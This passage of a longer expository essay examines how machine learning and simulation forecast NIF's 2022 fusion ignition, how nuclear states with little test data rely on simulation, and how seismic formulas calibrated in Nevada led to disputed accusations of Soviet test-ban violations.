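The experiments continued, and *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning* reports more than 120 with frozen fuel layers over eight years, none of which ignited. But they gave modellers a growing record of where the simulations went wrong, and some modellers trained neural networks to correct the errors. *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (2021) describes a network that was trained on simulations and then had its later layers retrained on real shots to predict what the instruments would record. Although the simulations were one-dimensional and took little compute, the corrected model predicted most quantities to within 10 percent across a broad range of experiments. The paper also acknowledges that the underlying models are often accurate only in a small part of the range of possible designs.

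In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser light, far more than any before it. The scientists tried to repeat it, but each attempt released less energy. The design was extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsules and in how the laser fired. That December, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021), the government still believed the facility as built would not achieve ignition.

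After one good shot had shown what the design could do, the disappointing repeats gave the modellers valuable data on how much its performance varied. Kritcher, Kruse and colleagues described a statistical model of that variation in an abstract for an October 2022 meeting, two months before the shot that ignited.

### How the team made its forecast

The forecast started from the August 2021 design. Kruse, Kur and colleagues report in *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations* that by October 2022 the group had run tens of thousands of two-dimensional simulations of that shot. Kustowski and colleagues put the number needed at about 30,000. Each simulation used a different combination of eight inputs describing possible variations or faults, such as uneven compression or contaminated fuel. The team then trained a neural network on the results as a surrogate for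 the simulation, because the next step required about a million evaluations, far too many to simulate directly.

The team then worked backwards from the measurements of each real shot. They fed combinations of flaws into the surrogate and gave a higher probability to those that better reproduced the measurements. They combined the results to estimate how the flaws varied from shot to shot. A diagram of this step shows just four shots, fired between August and November 2021.

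Meanwhile Livermore's designers had prepared a new target for a laser upgraded to 2.05 megajoules. The modellers had perhaps two weeks to make a prediction before a shot, too little time for another 30,000 simulations. They adjusted their estimate of the flaws slightly for the new design and ran a few dozen simulations at carefully chosen points. They used these to retrain the existing surrogate, a technique called transfer learning. They then applied the expected range of flaws to the retrained surrogate and calculated how often the fusion energy would exceed the laser energy.

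A catapult shows why a modest change in design can change the odds so much. Suppose it would throw a stone 100 metres if it worked perfectly, but worn parts shorten the throw by 0 to 40 percent, with every loss in that range equally likely. To clear a wall 90 metres away, it can lose at most 10 percent, so its chance is 10 in 40, or 25 percent. A stronger catapult with a perfect range of 120 metres can lose up to 25 percent and still clear the wall, so with the same range of losses its chance is 25 in 40, or 62.5 percent.

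The calculation depends on that last assumption. If the stronger catapult strains its parts more and loses between 10 and 50 percent, its chance falls to 37.5 percent, and tests of the old catapult would not have revealed this. The fusion forecast had the same weakness. It also accounted for each shot's shortfall by adjusting the simulation's inputs, so an error in the physics could have been mistaken for a flaw in the capsule or the laser. The forecast could still be right despite such an error if the error affected the old and new designs in much the same way. That was more plausible for a design similar to the August 2021 one than for a very different one.

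On 5 December 2022, the new design released 3.15 megajoules of energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, about one and a half times what the laser delivered.

### Fifty percent or seventy

Livermore has published several figures for the chance of ignition. In a November 2023 talk, Kustowski and colleagues gave 7 percent for the August 2021 design and 48 percent for the new one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, from June 2023, gives 17.3 and 50.2 percent. In *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (*Science*, 2025), Spears, Brandon and colleagues report that the team used the model before the experiment to predict a probability above 70 percent.

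| Account | Date | August 2021 design | December 2022 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory director, quoted by FedScoop | December 2022 | not given | "better than 50%" |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | June 2023 | 17.3% | 50.2% |
| Kustowski and colleagues | November 2023 | 7% | 48% |
| Spears and colleagues | August 2025 | not given | over 70% |

The figure issued before the shot was about 50 percent. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, gave it at the press conference announcing the result, eight days after the shot. Kruse and colleagues give the same figure, and a talk announcement from Imperial College London says the modelling produced it a week before the experiment. The laboratory's 2023 article adds that the team finished its analysis in late November and showed the results to senior managers a few days before the shot.

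The higher figure seems to come from a later version of the model. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives it as 74 percent and reports that changes to the model's physics after the original forecast raised the probability from 50 to 70 percent. This explanation rests on a reporter's paraphrase of Kelli Humbird, one of the paper's authors, and is hard to reconcile with the wording in *Science*, but the evidence for 50 percent is strong without it. The revised model may well be better, but its 74 percent is weaker evidence than the original 50, because the people who revised the model knew that the shot had ignited. That knowledge could have influenced their choices even if they never tuned the model to that result.

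The two accounts give nearly the same chance of ignition for the new design, 48 and 50.2 percent, but their figures for the old design differ enough to matter. By one account, the new design was about three times as likely to ignite as the old one, and by the other, about seven times. Neither account explains the discrepancy. The team was evidently more certain that the new design was better than about how much better it was.

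### Why it worked the second time

Clark and colleagues used Livermore's simulation code, HYDRA, in 2012, and their simulated outputs were five to ten times too high. Ten years later, the laboratory used the same code for the simulations behind its successful forecast. The code and the computers had improved in the meantime, but in September 2022, three months before ignition, Brian Spears, who led the laboratory's work on combining AI with simulation, said that the models were approximate and had shortcomings (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2022).

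The modellers also had to extrapolate much less than the original designers, who went from a 120-kilojoule laser to one fifteen times as powerful. In 2022 the laser energy rose by 8 percent, and the fusion output had to rise by about half to pass the threshold. The team had recent measurements from a very similar design, including several failures, so it could predict how a known experiment would change instead of modelling an unfamiliar one from scratch.

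The new measurements were only partly responsible. FedScoop reports that the designers used traditional methods for the December shot and brought in machine learning only to predict the result, so physicists working with ordinary simulations had already chosen changes that helped. Without a simulation, the team could have learned from the four earlier shots how much the old design varied, but not how the new one would respond. Nobody seems to have measured how much the 2021 results contributed by publishing a forecast of the December shot that used the same simulations without them. The closest evidence is the 2021 network that learned from real shots to turn crude simulations into good predictions, which suggests that the 2021 results contributed a great deal.

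In 2010 Livermore was unusually well equipped to simulate fusion, with some of the world's fastest computers, decades of experience with fusion codes and access to the records of US nuclear tests, but its simulations were still wrong. If a treaty had forbidden the experiments, its scientists might have gone on believing that the original design would ignite. However, a handful of results from just below the ignition threshold were enough for a useful forecast of success, so a ban that permitted experiments up to that point would have concealed much less than one that stopped them all.

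Newer AI methods also use data from real shots. *Decomposition-Guided Diffusion Language Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion Prediction* (2026) applies pretrained language models to these experiments, apparently for the first time, and introduces a benchmark that pairs 50,000 simulations with 232 real shots.

### How much one success can prove

A 50 percent forecast would have been defensible whether or not the fuel ignited. The result is still evidence, but its strength depends on what the forecast is compared with. Suppose someone thought the team's model was as likely to be right as a pessimistic one that put the new design's chance of ignition at 7 percent. Ignition was about seven times as likely under the team's model, so after the shot that person should be about 88 percent confident in it. But the same result favors a model that put the chance at 100 percent over the team's model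 by two to one. The codes of 2010 to 2012 were optimistic in this way, and only their earlier failures show that such optimism was a mistake.

A single shot also does little to show whether the original forecast or the revised one is better. A success favours a 74 percent forecast over a 50 percent forecast by only about three to two. The facility would need to fire the same design about 25 times on average to reach odds of twenty to one between them. Humbird told Gizmodo that the facility can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year.

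The forecast gave a range of possible outputs as well as a yes or no, and Spears recalled that the measured result fell towards the upper end of the middle half of that range. This is encouraging, though only half of all results would fall in the middle half even if the model were perfectly accurate. Humbird said in the laboratory's 2023 article that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model" and that the team hoped to test it on the next several experiments.

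The team went on to predict later shots, including repeats of the new design. Kustowski and colleagues wrote in their slides that these shots "validated the predictions". Their abstract for the same talk is more careful, saying that the later experiments they had predicted "begin to form a validation set". Most of this evidence comes from the people who built the model, and it concerns designs close to those they had already measured.

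Humbird wrote in *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments* (2024) that truly predictive models of these experiments remained a challenge. Modellers could often explain a shot afterwards by tuning the uncertain inputs to a detailed simulation, but to forecast one they had to know in advance what would go wrong. By then Humbird's team had made its first predictions to test how well the model extrapolates from 1.9 to 2.2 megajoules of laser energy, an increase of about 16 percent.

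## Nuclear states with few tests or none

The United States had the results of about 1,000 explosions when it began to rely on simulation. Other countries have said they could stop testing after far fewer. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, last reviewed in October 2025, lists 2,056 tests by eight countries.

| Country | Tests | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1945 | 1992 |
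| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | 1949 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1960 | 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1952 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1964 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1974 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | 1998 |

These totals are only a rough guide to how much data each country has. They count devices exploded together as one test, so India's six devices count as three tests and Pakistan's six count as two. They also don't show how much the instruments recorded in each test.

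The number of tests a country has carried out explains little by itself, as Britain and France show. In 1995 The Independent reported that Britain and the United States were using old test data and better computer programs to move their work into the laboratory, and believed they could vouch for their existing weapons that way. France had carried out more than four times as many tests as Britain, but its government said it needed more tests. Britain had the United States as a partner, and had held 24 of its 45 tests jointly with it. The French Senate (1995) considered whether France could also get simulation techniques from the United States, and concluded that this would be technically difficult, because the two countries' weapons used different technologies, and politically awkward, because France wanted an independent deterrent.

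### France's last six tests

French weapons scientists began to think about laboratory substitutes for testing in 1989, according to an official history by CEA (2025), the atomic energy commission whose military division designs France's warheads. In 1991 they started a programme to prepare for limits on testing. The programme was still new when President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992, without really consulting the scientists or the armed forces. Roger Baléras, who ran the military division, objected that France needed more tests, with many instruments attached, before it could rely entirely on simulation. His colleagues also remembered that the Americans had struggled to resume testing and certify new warheads after a pause from 1958 to 1961.

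A commission that Mitterrand appointed in 1993 recommended new tests, but he held none. His successor, Jacques Chirac, took office in May 1995. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that within weeks a panel of military experts told him scientists needed more tests to gather enough information to modernise the arsenal by simulation. On 13 June Chirac announced a final series of tests. He said France would sign the test ban treaty in autumn 1996, but first it had to be able to move to simulation, as other countries could.

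The French Senate's report, whose author supported the decision, explains the reasoning. The scientists planned to adjust their simulations against experiments repeatedly until they no longer needed nuclear explosions to do so. To reach that point, they wanted a "reference" campaign, a last set of explosions to provide measurements for calibration. The report adds that they had scheduled such experiments for 1992, but the moratorium prevented them.

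Chirac had allowed for up to eight explosions, and France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996. According to the CEA history, five were meant to validate the move to simulation and the sixth to certify a submarine-launched warhead. In February 1996 Chirac declared that France now had everything it needed to take on the technological challenge of simulation (CEA, *La simulation au service de la garantie de la fiabilité*, 2026).

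France had the data by then, but not yet the computers. The programme's first supercomputer started work in 2001, and its giant laser, a counterpart to the National Ignition Facility, in 2014. The current machines are at least 20,000 times faster than the one from 2001. French planners could reasonably expect computers to keep improving after 1996, but not another chance to test. Their decision to test first is good evidence that they thought faster computers could not replace the missing measurements.

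The French tests are weaker evidence that the people who asked for them needed the data. Those people would have to guarantee the weapons, so they had good reason to want more data than they needed, and nobody tried to manage without it. France may also have had other motives. The Independent suggested that it wanted to demonstrate its independence and feared being left behind technically. Strategic analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* thought the political damage had almost certainly outweighed the military gain, although they could not see what the tests had measured.

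In 2009 France certified a new air-launched warhead, which the CEA describes as the world's first nuclear weapon guaranteed by simulation. A submarine-launched one followed in 2015. The CEA acknowledges that its laboratory experiments check the models "by parts", whereas a nuclear test checked everything at once. Since testing ended, the director of the CEA's military division has been solely responsible for guaranteeing to the president that the weapons work. The defence ministry estimates that guaranteeing them this way costs 60 percent less than testing did.

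The French government also limited what it expected from simulation. Its 2008 defence white paper said the programme was intended only to keep existing nuclear weapons adapted to ageing, changing defences and advances in science, not to develop new families of weapons. The American programme works within a similar limit.

### India's dispute over 1998

India made a similar claim for simulation after exploding three devices at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, on 11 May 1998. The government announced that the tests had provided a valuable database and should lead to "a sound computer simulation capability". Two days later it exploded two smaller devices. *Indian government statement on nuclear tests* (1998) listed better computer simulation among the purposes of these two explosions and said that the planned series was complete.

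One of the devices India exploded on 11 May was a thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb. India put its yield at 43 kilotons, the energy released by 43,000 tonnes of TNT. Foreign seismologists disagreed. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a specialist blog, cites an estimate of only 12 kilotons for all three explosions that day, and reports that US intelligence analysts also thought the thermonuclear device had not worked as planned. Indian scientists rejected these conclusions.

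In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had directed the preparation of the test site, said the foreign doubters were right. According to *India testing the heavy waters?* (Medcalf, 2009), he was the first participant in the tests to do so publicly, and he argued that India should refuse to sign the test ban treaty and test again. He set out his evidence in *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (Santhanam, 2009), a newspaper article written with Ashok Parthasarathi, a former government science adviser. The Defence Research and Development Organisation, his employer in 1998, had run the seismic instruments at the site. He wrote that they showed a yield far below the prediction of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which was responsible for the device. He added that an explosion as large as the centre claimed would have left a wide crater and destroyed the equipment standing over the shaft, but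 that there was no crater and the equipment survived.

The two organisations had already argued about this in private. Santhanam writes that they met in late 1998 and neither would give way, so the national security adviser took a voice vote among those present, including the military chiefs, and announced that the government would stand by the Bhabha centre's view.

Officials replied to Santhanam within days. Rediff's *Pokhran II row* (2009) quotes Anil Kakodkar, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had headed the Bhabha centre in 1998. He said that India needed no more tests because it had "enough data" and a comprehensive simulation capability. Later that month he said that the tests had met all their objectives and that India had a deterrent of up to 200 kilotons, as Rediff's *India can build upto 200 kiloton bomb* (2009) reports. R. Chidambaram, the government's principal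 scientific adviser and a leading figure in the 1998 tests, said that anyone who questioned the yield was obliged to produce scientific evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *India's NSA*.

According to Santhanam, the Bhabha centre's scientists answered that the ground at Pokhran differed from the ground at other test sites, that the seismic instruments had been faulty, and that radioactivity in samples drilled from the site agreed with a yield of 50 kilotons, give or take 10. Santhanam objected that they had accepted the same instruments' reading for another device, exploded only a few hundred metres away. He also wanted them to publish the exact level of radioactivity, which Chidambaram had called only "significant". P.K. Iyengar, another former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had told him that a reactor could produce traces of the same radioactive substances without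 any fusion.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the evidence they would need is secret, including the readings taken near the shafts, the defence organisation's 1998 report and the full analysis of the samples. Foreign seismologists have recordings made much further away. To estimate the yield from these, they have to assume how the ground at Pokhran carries a shock, which is also disputed.

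It is also not enough to trust the better-placed witness, because Kakodkar was defending the work of a centre he had led and Santhanam was campaigning against a treaty. Varadarajan (2009), in *'Fizzle' claim for thermonuclear test refuted*, recalls Santhanam saying on television two years earlier that India had clearly declared it needed no more tests and should have no difficulty making that position legally binding, unless international security conditions changed. That remark is hard to reconcile with his later demand for more tests, but he may only have been describing government policy, and it does not affect his instrument readings.

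Even if the yield were settled, it would remain unclear whether India has enough data for simulation. A failed test can be very informative, as the failures at the National Ignition Facility were, but only if the modellers accept that it failed. If Indian scientists calibrated their programs to 43 kilotons and the device in fact released much less, the programs now reproduce the wrong yield. India has announced no second thermonuclear test that could expose the error. If the officials are right about the yield, the 200 kilotons that Kakodkar claimed is still more than four times the largest yield India has reported for any of its devices. That figure is an extrapolation unless India has evidence that it has not made public.

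### Weapons without a full test

Some countries have gone without a full test. The United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima in 1945 without having tested that type. In 1995 the French Senate report listed Israel, India and Pakistan as probable nuclear powers, although India had then held only one test and Pakistan none. Israel still has no officially confirmed test, although many experts suspect one in 1979. The same report warned that a test ban might not stop a determined state from acquiring fairly crude weapons.

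In the 1960s, the US government studied whether physicists with access only to open literature could design a credible nuclear weapon. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of the exercise, the verdict was that they could, but the physicists saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing. Nobody built or exploded a device, and the "test" that concluded the exercise was hypothetical, so the verdict is only an expert judgement of a design on paper. It agrees with the French warning that a lack of test data is less of an obstacle to a crude weapon than to an advanced one.

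### Who would learn most from new tests

President Trump's October 2025 statement about nuclear testing revived an argument about who benefits from the current moratorium. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth defended testing, arguing that a country that knows its weapons work is less likely to end up in a nuclear conflict. Specialists interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, replied that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States would then give up the advantage of having by far the largest archive of test data.

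The argument assumes, first, that each new test is worth less to a country that has already held many. Simple statistics partly support this. Suppose three teams measure the same quantity with equally good instruments and only random error. The uncertainty in each team's average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. If the teams have made 3, 45 and 1,030 measurements, ten more each will cut the first team's uncertainty by about half, the second's by about 10 percent and the third's by about 0.5 percent.

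However, different nuclear tests can measure different things. One reading of the student's spring at 10 cm was worth more than any number of readings below 3 cm. Similarly, a country with a huge archive might learn a great deal from testing something the archive does not cover, which is why some Americans want to test new designs. It might also have better instruments and programs, and so learn more from each explosion. The argument is most convincing if the United States would mainly recheck familiar weapons while countries with less data explored designs new to them.

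It also assumes that computing cannot make up for missing tests. If it could, countries with little test data would catch up by buying faster computers, whether or not anyone tested. Alves Lozano (2025), in *From Ground Zero to Zeroes and Ones*, urges governments to invest in simulation instead of explosions, but notes that today's simulation tools draw on decades of test data. Supporters of the test ban rely on the same assumption. *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups published by the Arms Control Association, says the ban directly limits every country's ability to develop new or more advanced weapons.

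The case is clearer for China, with 45 tests, than for Russia, with 715. Senator Rosen based her warning about the two countries on their less advanced simulations, which in Russia's case suggests a shortage of good programs or computers more than of old test results. New tests might still help Russia, but if better computing would help it just as much, the moratorium protects less of the American lead than the argument implies.

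France's decision to test in 1995 supports the view that data matters more, since its government accepted worldwide protests to get a few more results before the treaty banned testing. India would gain little from a return to testing if Kakodkar was right that it already has enough data, but it would be among the countries that gain most if Santhanam was right.

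## Detecting banned tests with few examples to learn from

A test ban also deprives its enforcers of data. Seismologists and inspectors have to recognise rare, illegal explosions, often in places where nobody has measured an explosion of known size, so they depend on formulas and simulations calibrated elsewhere. During the Cold War, a formula calibrated mainly in Nevada led the United States to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty it was probably keeping.

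### What the test ban treaty forbids

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define the boundary between an explosion and a permitted experiment. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that American negotiators pointed out that even an inert lump of plutonium releases a little fission energy, so a literal limit of zero made no sense. They proposed to ban any explosive test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however little energy it releases. Other nuclear powers have largely adopted this reading, which is why subcritical experiments are legal.

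The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 187 signatories but is not yet in force. In a statement published by the Arms Control Association in May 2026, campaign groups blame Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 and eight key states that have not ratified the treaty, including the United States and China. Signatories must already respect the treaty's purpose, but nobody can order a short-notice inspection of a suspected test site until it takes effect.

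The treaty's preparatory commission already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record sound in the air too low for people to hear. Their recordings can show where and when something exploded. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive material from the air, which can show that the explosion was nuclear.

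Only North Korea has announced any tests since 1998, six in all, so the network has had few declared tests for practice. If a detection program recognised all six, that would be encouraging, but a program that caught only 60 percent of tests would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing as well. Success on these six would also be little guide to how the program would perform in another country, where the rock is different.

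### A formula calibrated in Nevada

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited their underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither ratified it until 1990, but both said they had kept to the limit since 1976. Seismic stations worldwide could easily detect explosions of that size, so the two countries argued about how large each one was.

Seismologists first measured an explosion's magnitude, m, from the strength of waves that had travelled through the body of the Earth. They then worked out the yield Y, in kilotons, from the formula

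m = a + b log Y

The logarithm is to base 10, so a tenfold increase in yield adds b to the magnitude. Finding a and b required explosions of known yield. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that the American formula came from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

Solving the formula for yield gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b), so a small error in a has a large effect on the estimate. If a is too low by 0.35 and b is 0.75, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then be estimated at about 440 kilotons.

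The Nevada value of *a* was too low for Soviet tests. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of the waves passing through it. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs much less, so the same explosion there produces a stronger signal at distant stations. The French site in Algeria resembled Nevada in this respect, so adding data from this second country could not expose the problem.

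Two explosions in the 1960s gave early warning that a formula based on Nevada tests could overestimate yields elsewhere. In 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of chemical explosive in Kyrgyzstan and told American negotiators that its seismic signal matched that of a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter rejected the claim because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) write in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* that the claim is understandable now that seismologists know how the two regions differ. In 1965 the United States exploded a device called Longshot on an Alaskan island. Its announced yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300.

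Later research produced separate constants for each site. Khalturin and colleagues quote them:

- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Explosions of the same yield have a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk than at Nevada, by an estimated 0.5 units. That estimate is right for small explosions, but the gap narrows to 0.40 at 150 kilotons because the two sites' formulas have different slopes. A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk should have a magnitude of 6.08, which the Nevada formula converts into 467 kilotons. To allow for this, an analyst can subtract a correction from the magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The table shows how much the estimated yield depends on that correction.

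| Correction to the magnitude | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kt |
| 0.20 | 264 kt |
| 0.35 | 173 kt |
| 0.40 | 150 kt |
| 0.45 | 130 kt |

The constants the US government used were classified, so these are not its actual estimates. But the government did use a correction of 0.20, which makes a legal test look like a flagrant violation when combined with the published constants.

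### Nine years of accusations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. President Jimmy Carter's administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the office's scientific advisers unanimously agreed that the formula needed a correction for Soviet tests, but they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. According to van der Vink and Paine, they wanted to be fairly sure they didn't underestimate a Soviet explosion. The smaller correction reduced the risk of missing a violation but raised the risk of a false accusation. From 1981 to 1990 the government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

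Without a Soviet explosion of known yield, seismologists looked for other ways to find the correction. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, used surface waves, which the hot rock under Nevada hardly affects. For 33 Soviet explosions, the Nevada formula for body waves gave yields three to four times higher than surface waves did. A correction of 0.45 made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk, and 0.35 did so for the Soviet Arctic site. A separate method, based on wave travel times, also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

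Even then, the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk came out at 155 to 195 kilotons, averaging about 175. Evernden and Marsh did not think this necessarily meant cheating, since a slight error in the formula or an unusual property of the rock could account for it. By their formula, raising the correction from 0.45 to about 0.50 would bring the average down to 150 kilotons. The seismic evidence therefore ruled out yields of 400 or 600 kilotons, but it could not show whether the Soviet Union had stayed within the limit.

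Officials overstated the uncertainty in seismic estimates of test yields. They described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials then told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a country cannot control the direction of the error, and van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or smaller. A country that tested repeatedly at that level would be unlikely to get such a low estimate every time.

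That argument applies only to random errors, which can be reduced by averaging measurements from many stations or combining several kinds of wave. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, together give an estimate accurate to a factor of about 1.5. But an error in *a* raises the estimate for every test at the site, and more recordings will not remove it. To correct it, seismologists needed at least one explosion of known yield at that site.

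The 1974 treaty required each country to give the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. American senators were reluctant to ratify it because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, and without ratification the United States did not get the data that would have improved its measurements.

Van der Vink and Paine believe that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the problem to delay a complete ban on testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had paid for seismic research near the Soviet test site, so he was not neutral. But they quote a former Pentagon official who said in 1988 that some colleagues saw the limitations of the government's preferred method as virtues, because discussing it used up time. Others had technical doubts about seismology. *Test ban compliance*, an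 article in *Science*, described remote seismic estimates as too inaccurate for effective verification.

### The joint experiments of 1988

In the government's preferred method, CORRTEX, technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the technicians calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. The Reagan administration expected the result to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons at Soviet sites, if the rock was of a kind familiar from American tests.

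CORRTEX needed calibration too. Van der Vink and Paine describe a 62-kiloton American test in granite for which the cable data gave yield estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. Analysts could get an average of 60 by using a narrower part of the recording, but they knew which part to use only from earlier tests in similar rock.

In 1987 specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. According to *Joint Verification Experiment*, they agreed on two nuclear explosions, one at each country's test site, with both sides measuring the yield on site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

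In Nevada, CORRTEX put the yield of the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, but American officials insisted that the true yield was below it. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that distant Soviet seismic stations, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. If 140 was right, CORRTEX was 11 to 16 percent too high, which was well within its claimed accuracy. A method could therefore be as accurate as claimed and still indicate a violation by a country that was testing just below the limit.

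The White House, by contrast, said in its statement on the Semipalatinsk explosion (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use.

The experiments also gave seismologists a Soviet explosion that both sides had measured at close range, which they had previously lacked. In June 1988 the two countries exchanged the data they had promised in 1974, including the yields of five past Soviet tests. The US government refused to publish these yields, although the Soviet Union had given permission. Outsiders got their first good check on seismic estimates in 1989, when a Soviet journal printed the yields of many old explosions. A station in Norway had recorded suitable waves from four of the more recent ones, and all four estimates were within 30 percent of the published yields. The sample was small and the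 yields came from the country under suspicion, but the result supported the view that seismology could be about as accurate as CORRTEX once it was calibrated against explosions of known yield.

In its February 1990 annual report on Soviet compliance, the government no longer called violations "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested some tests were over the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it came into force the same year, according to *Lab-to-Lab*. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) later reported that a new formula for Semipalatinsk, based on a consistent set of stations, was a remarkably good fit to the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

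A formula made for one kind of explosion can also mislead when applied to another. In the early 1990s, some experts feared that mining and construction blasts would swamp any network looking for small nuclear tests. The Semipalatinsk formula implied thousands of detectable blasts a year. Khalturin and colleagues found about a hundredth as many, because ordinary industrial blasts produce much weaker seismic signals than the formula implies. *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data* deals with a similar problem by giving upper and lower limits on an explosion's size instead of one figure. For one very low magnitude, the limits were equivalent to 0.03 and 9 kilograms of TNT, a 300-fold range.

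### Learning from simulated tests

The current dispute is about tests far smaller than 150 kilotons, for which there is hardly any public data, so De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues simulated examples. In their scenario, a country carries out a very small test inside a sealed steel vessel and then allows inspectors to hold a detector near the outside. The radioactive debris inside gives off gamma rays, and each substance emits them at its own set of energies. The detector records a spectrum, which is a count of the rays at each energy. A larger yield leaves more of the substances that fission produces, but the spectrum also depends on other features of the experiment that the inspectors may not know.

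The team simulated spectra for about 6.6 million combinations of yield, time since the test and other conditions, then made ten versions of each spectrum with different random noise, for a total of about 66 million. From each usable spectrum they calculated 82 ratios between fission-product signals and the plutonium signal. They trained several kinds of machine learning model to estimate the yield from these ratios, or to decide whether it exceeded a chosen limit. XGBoost, which combines many simple decision trees, performed best.

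Its estimates of the yield were wrong by 12.4 percent on average. With a limit equivalent to 1 kilogram of TNT, it classified more than 95 percent of tests correctly even when they were only 100 grams above or below the limit. Nearly all its mistakes were on tests close to the limit. With a 10-kilogram limit, it missed 2 percent of tests at 13 kilograms and wrongly flagged 13 percent of those at 9 kilograms.

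These scores come entirely from simulated data. The team kept all ten noisy versions of each spectrum together, so the model was never tested on one version after training on another. But the same programs produced both the training and test spectra, so an error in the simulated physics would not show up in the scores. The team also discarded spectra in which the plutonium signal was too weak to measure, so the accuracy figures don't cover every case an inspector might meet.

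The researchers tested extrapolation by training models on a narrow range of conditions and evaluating them on a wider one. The model that estimated yields was accurate within its training range but very inaccurate outside it. They recommend training on the widest plausible range, which is easy to do with simulations, but someone still has to judge which conditions are plausible.

Even an accurate yield estimate would not always settle whether a test was legal, because the accepted standard concerns the chain reaction, and gamma rays give only indirect evidence of it. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that governments might do better to agree on a maximum yield, which inspectors could check more easily. They do not expect much real test data to become available, but note that even a small amount could be used to adjust the model, as the fusion researchers did with their handful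 of real shots.

AI can also help decide which measurements to make first. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Scientists Investigate Use of AI to Speed Analysis of Nuclear Materials* (2025) describes a project that used AI and chemistry calculations to predict how substances in nuclear explosion debris would behave, so that chemists could choose their laboratory tests more quickly. Nic Uhnak, who led the work, called it "a baby step", and chemists would still have to carry out the tests.

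### When a good score means little

Rare events make detectors hard to judge even when real data exist. Suppose a program examines 100,000 earthquakes and mine blasts a year and wrongly flags one in a thousand as a banned test. It classifies 99.9 percent of them correctly but still raises 100 false alarms. If there is also one real test and the program catches it, only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

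Specialists from four US national laboratories discussed such problems at a 2023 meeting. Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* that when developers have only a few examples of the event they want to detect, the data they hold back for validation may not represent the cases their program will encounter. Developers may also inflate the program's score by reusing the same held-back data after each revision, the mistake that Oreskes and colleagues described among hydrologists. A program that passes a fair test can still get worse later, as the data it receives become less like the data it learned from.

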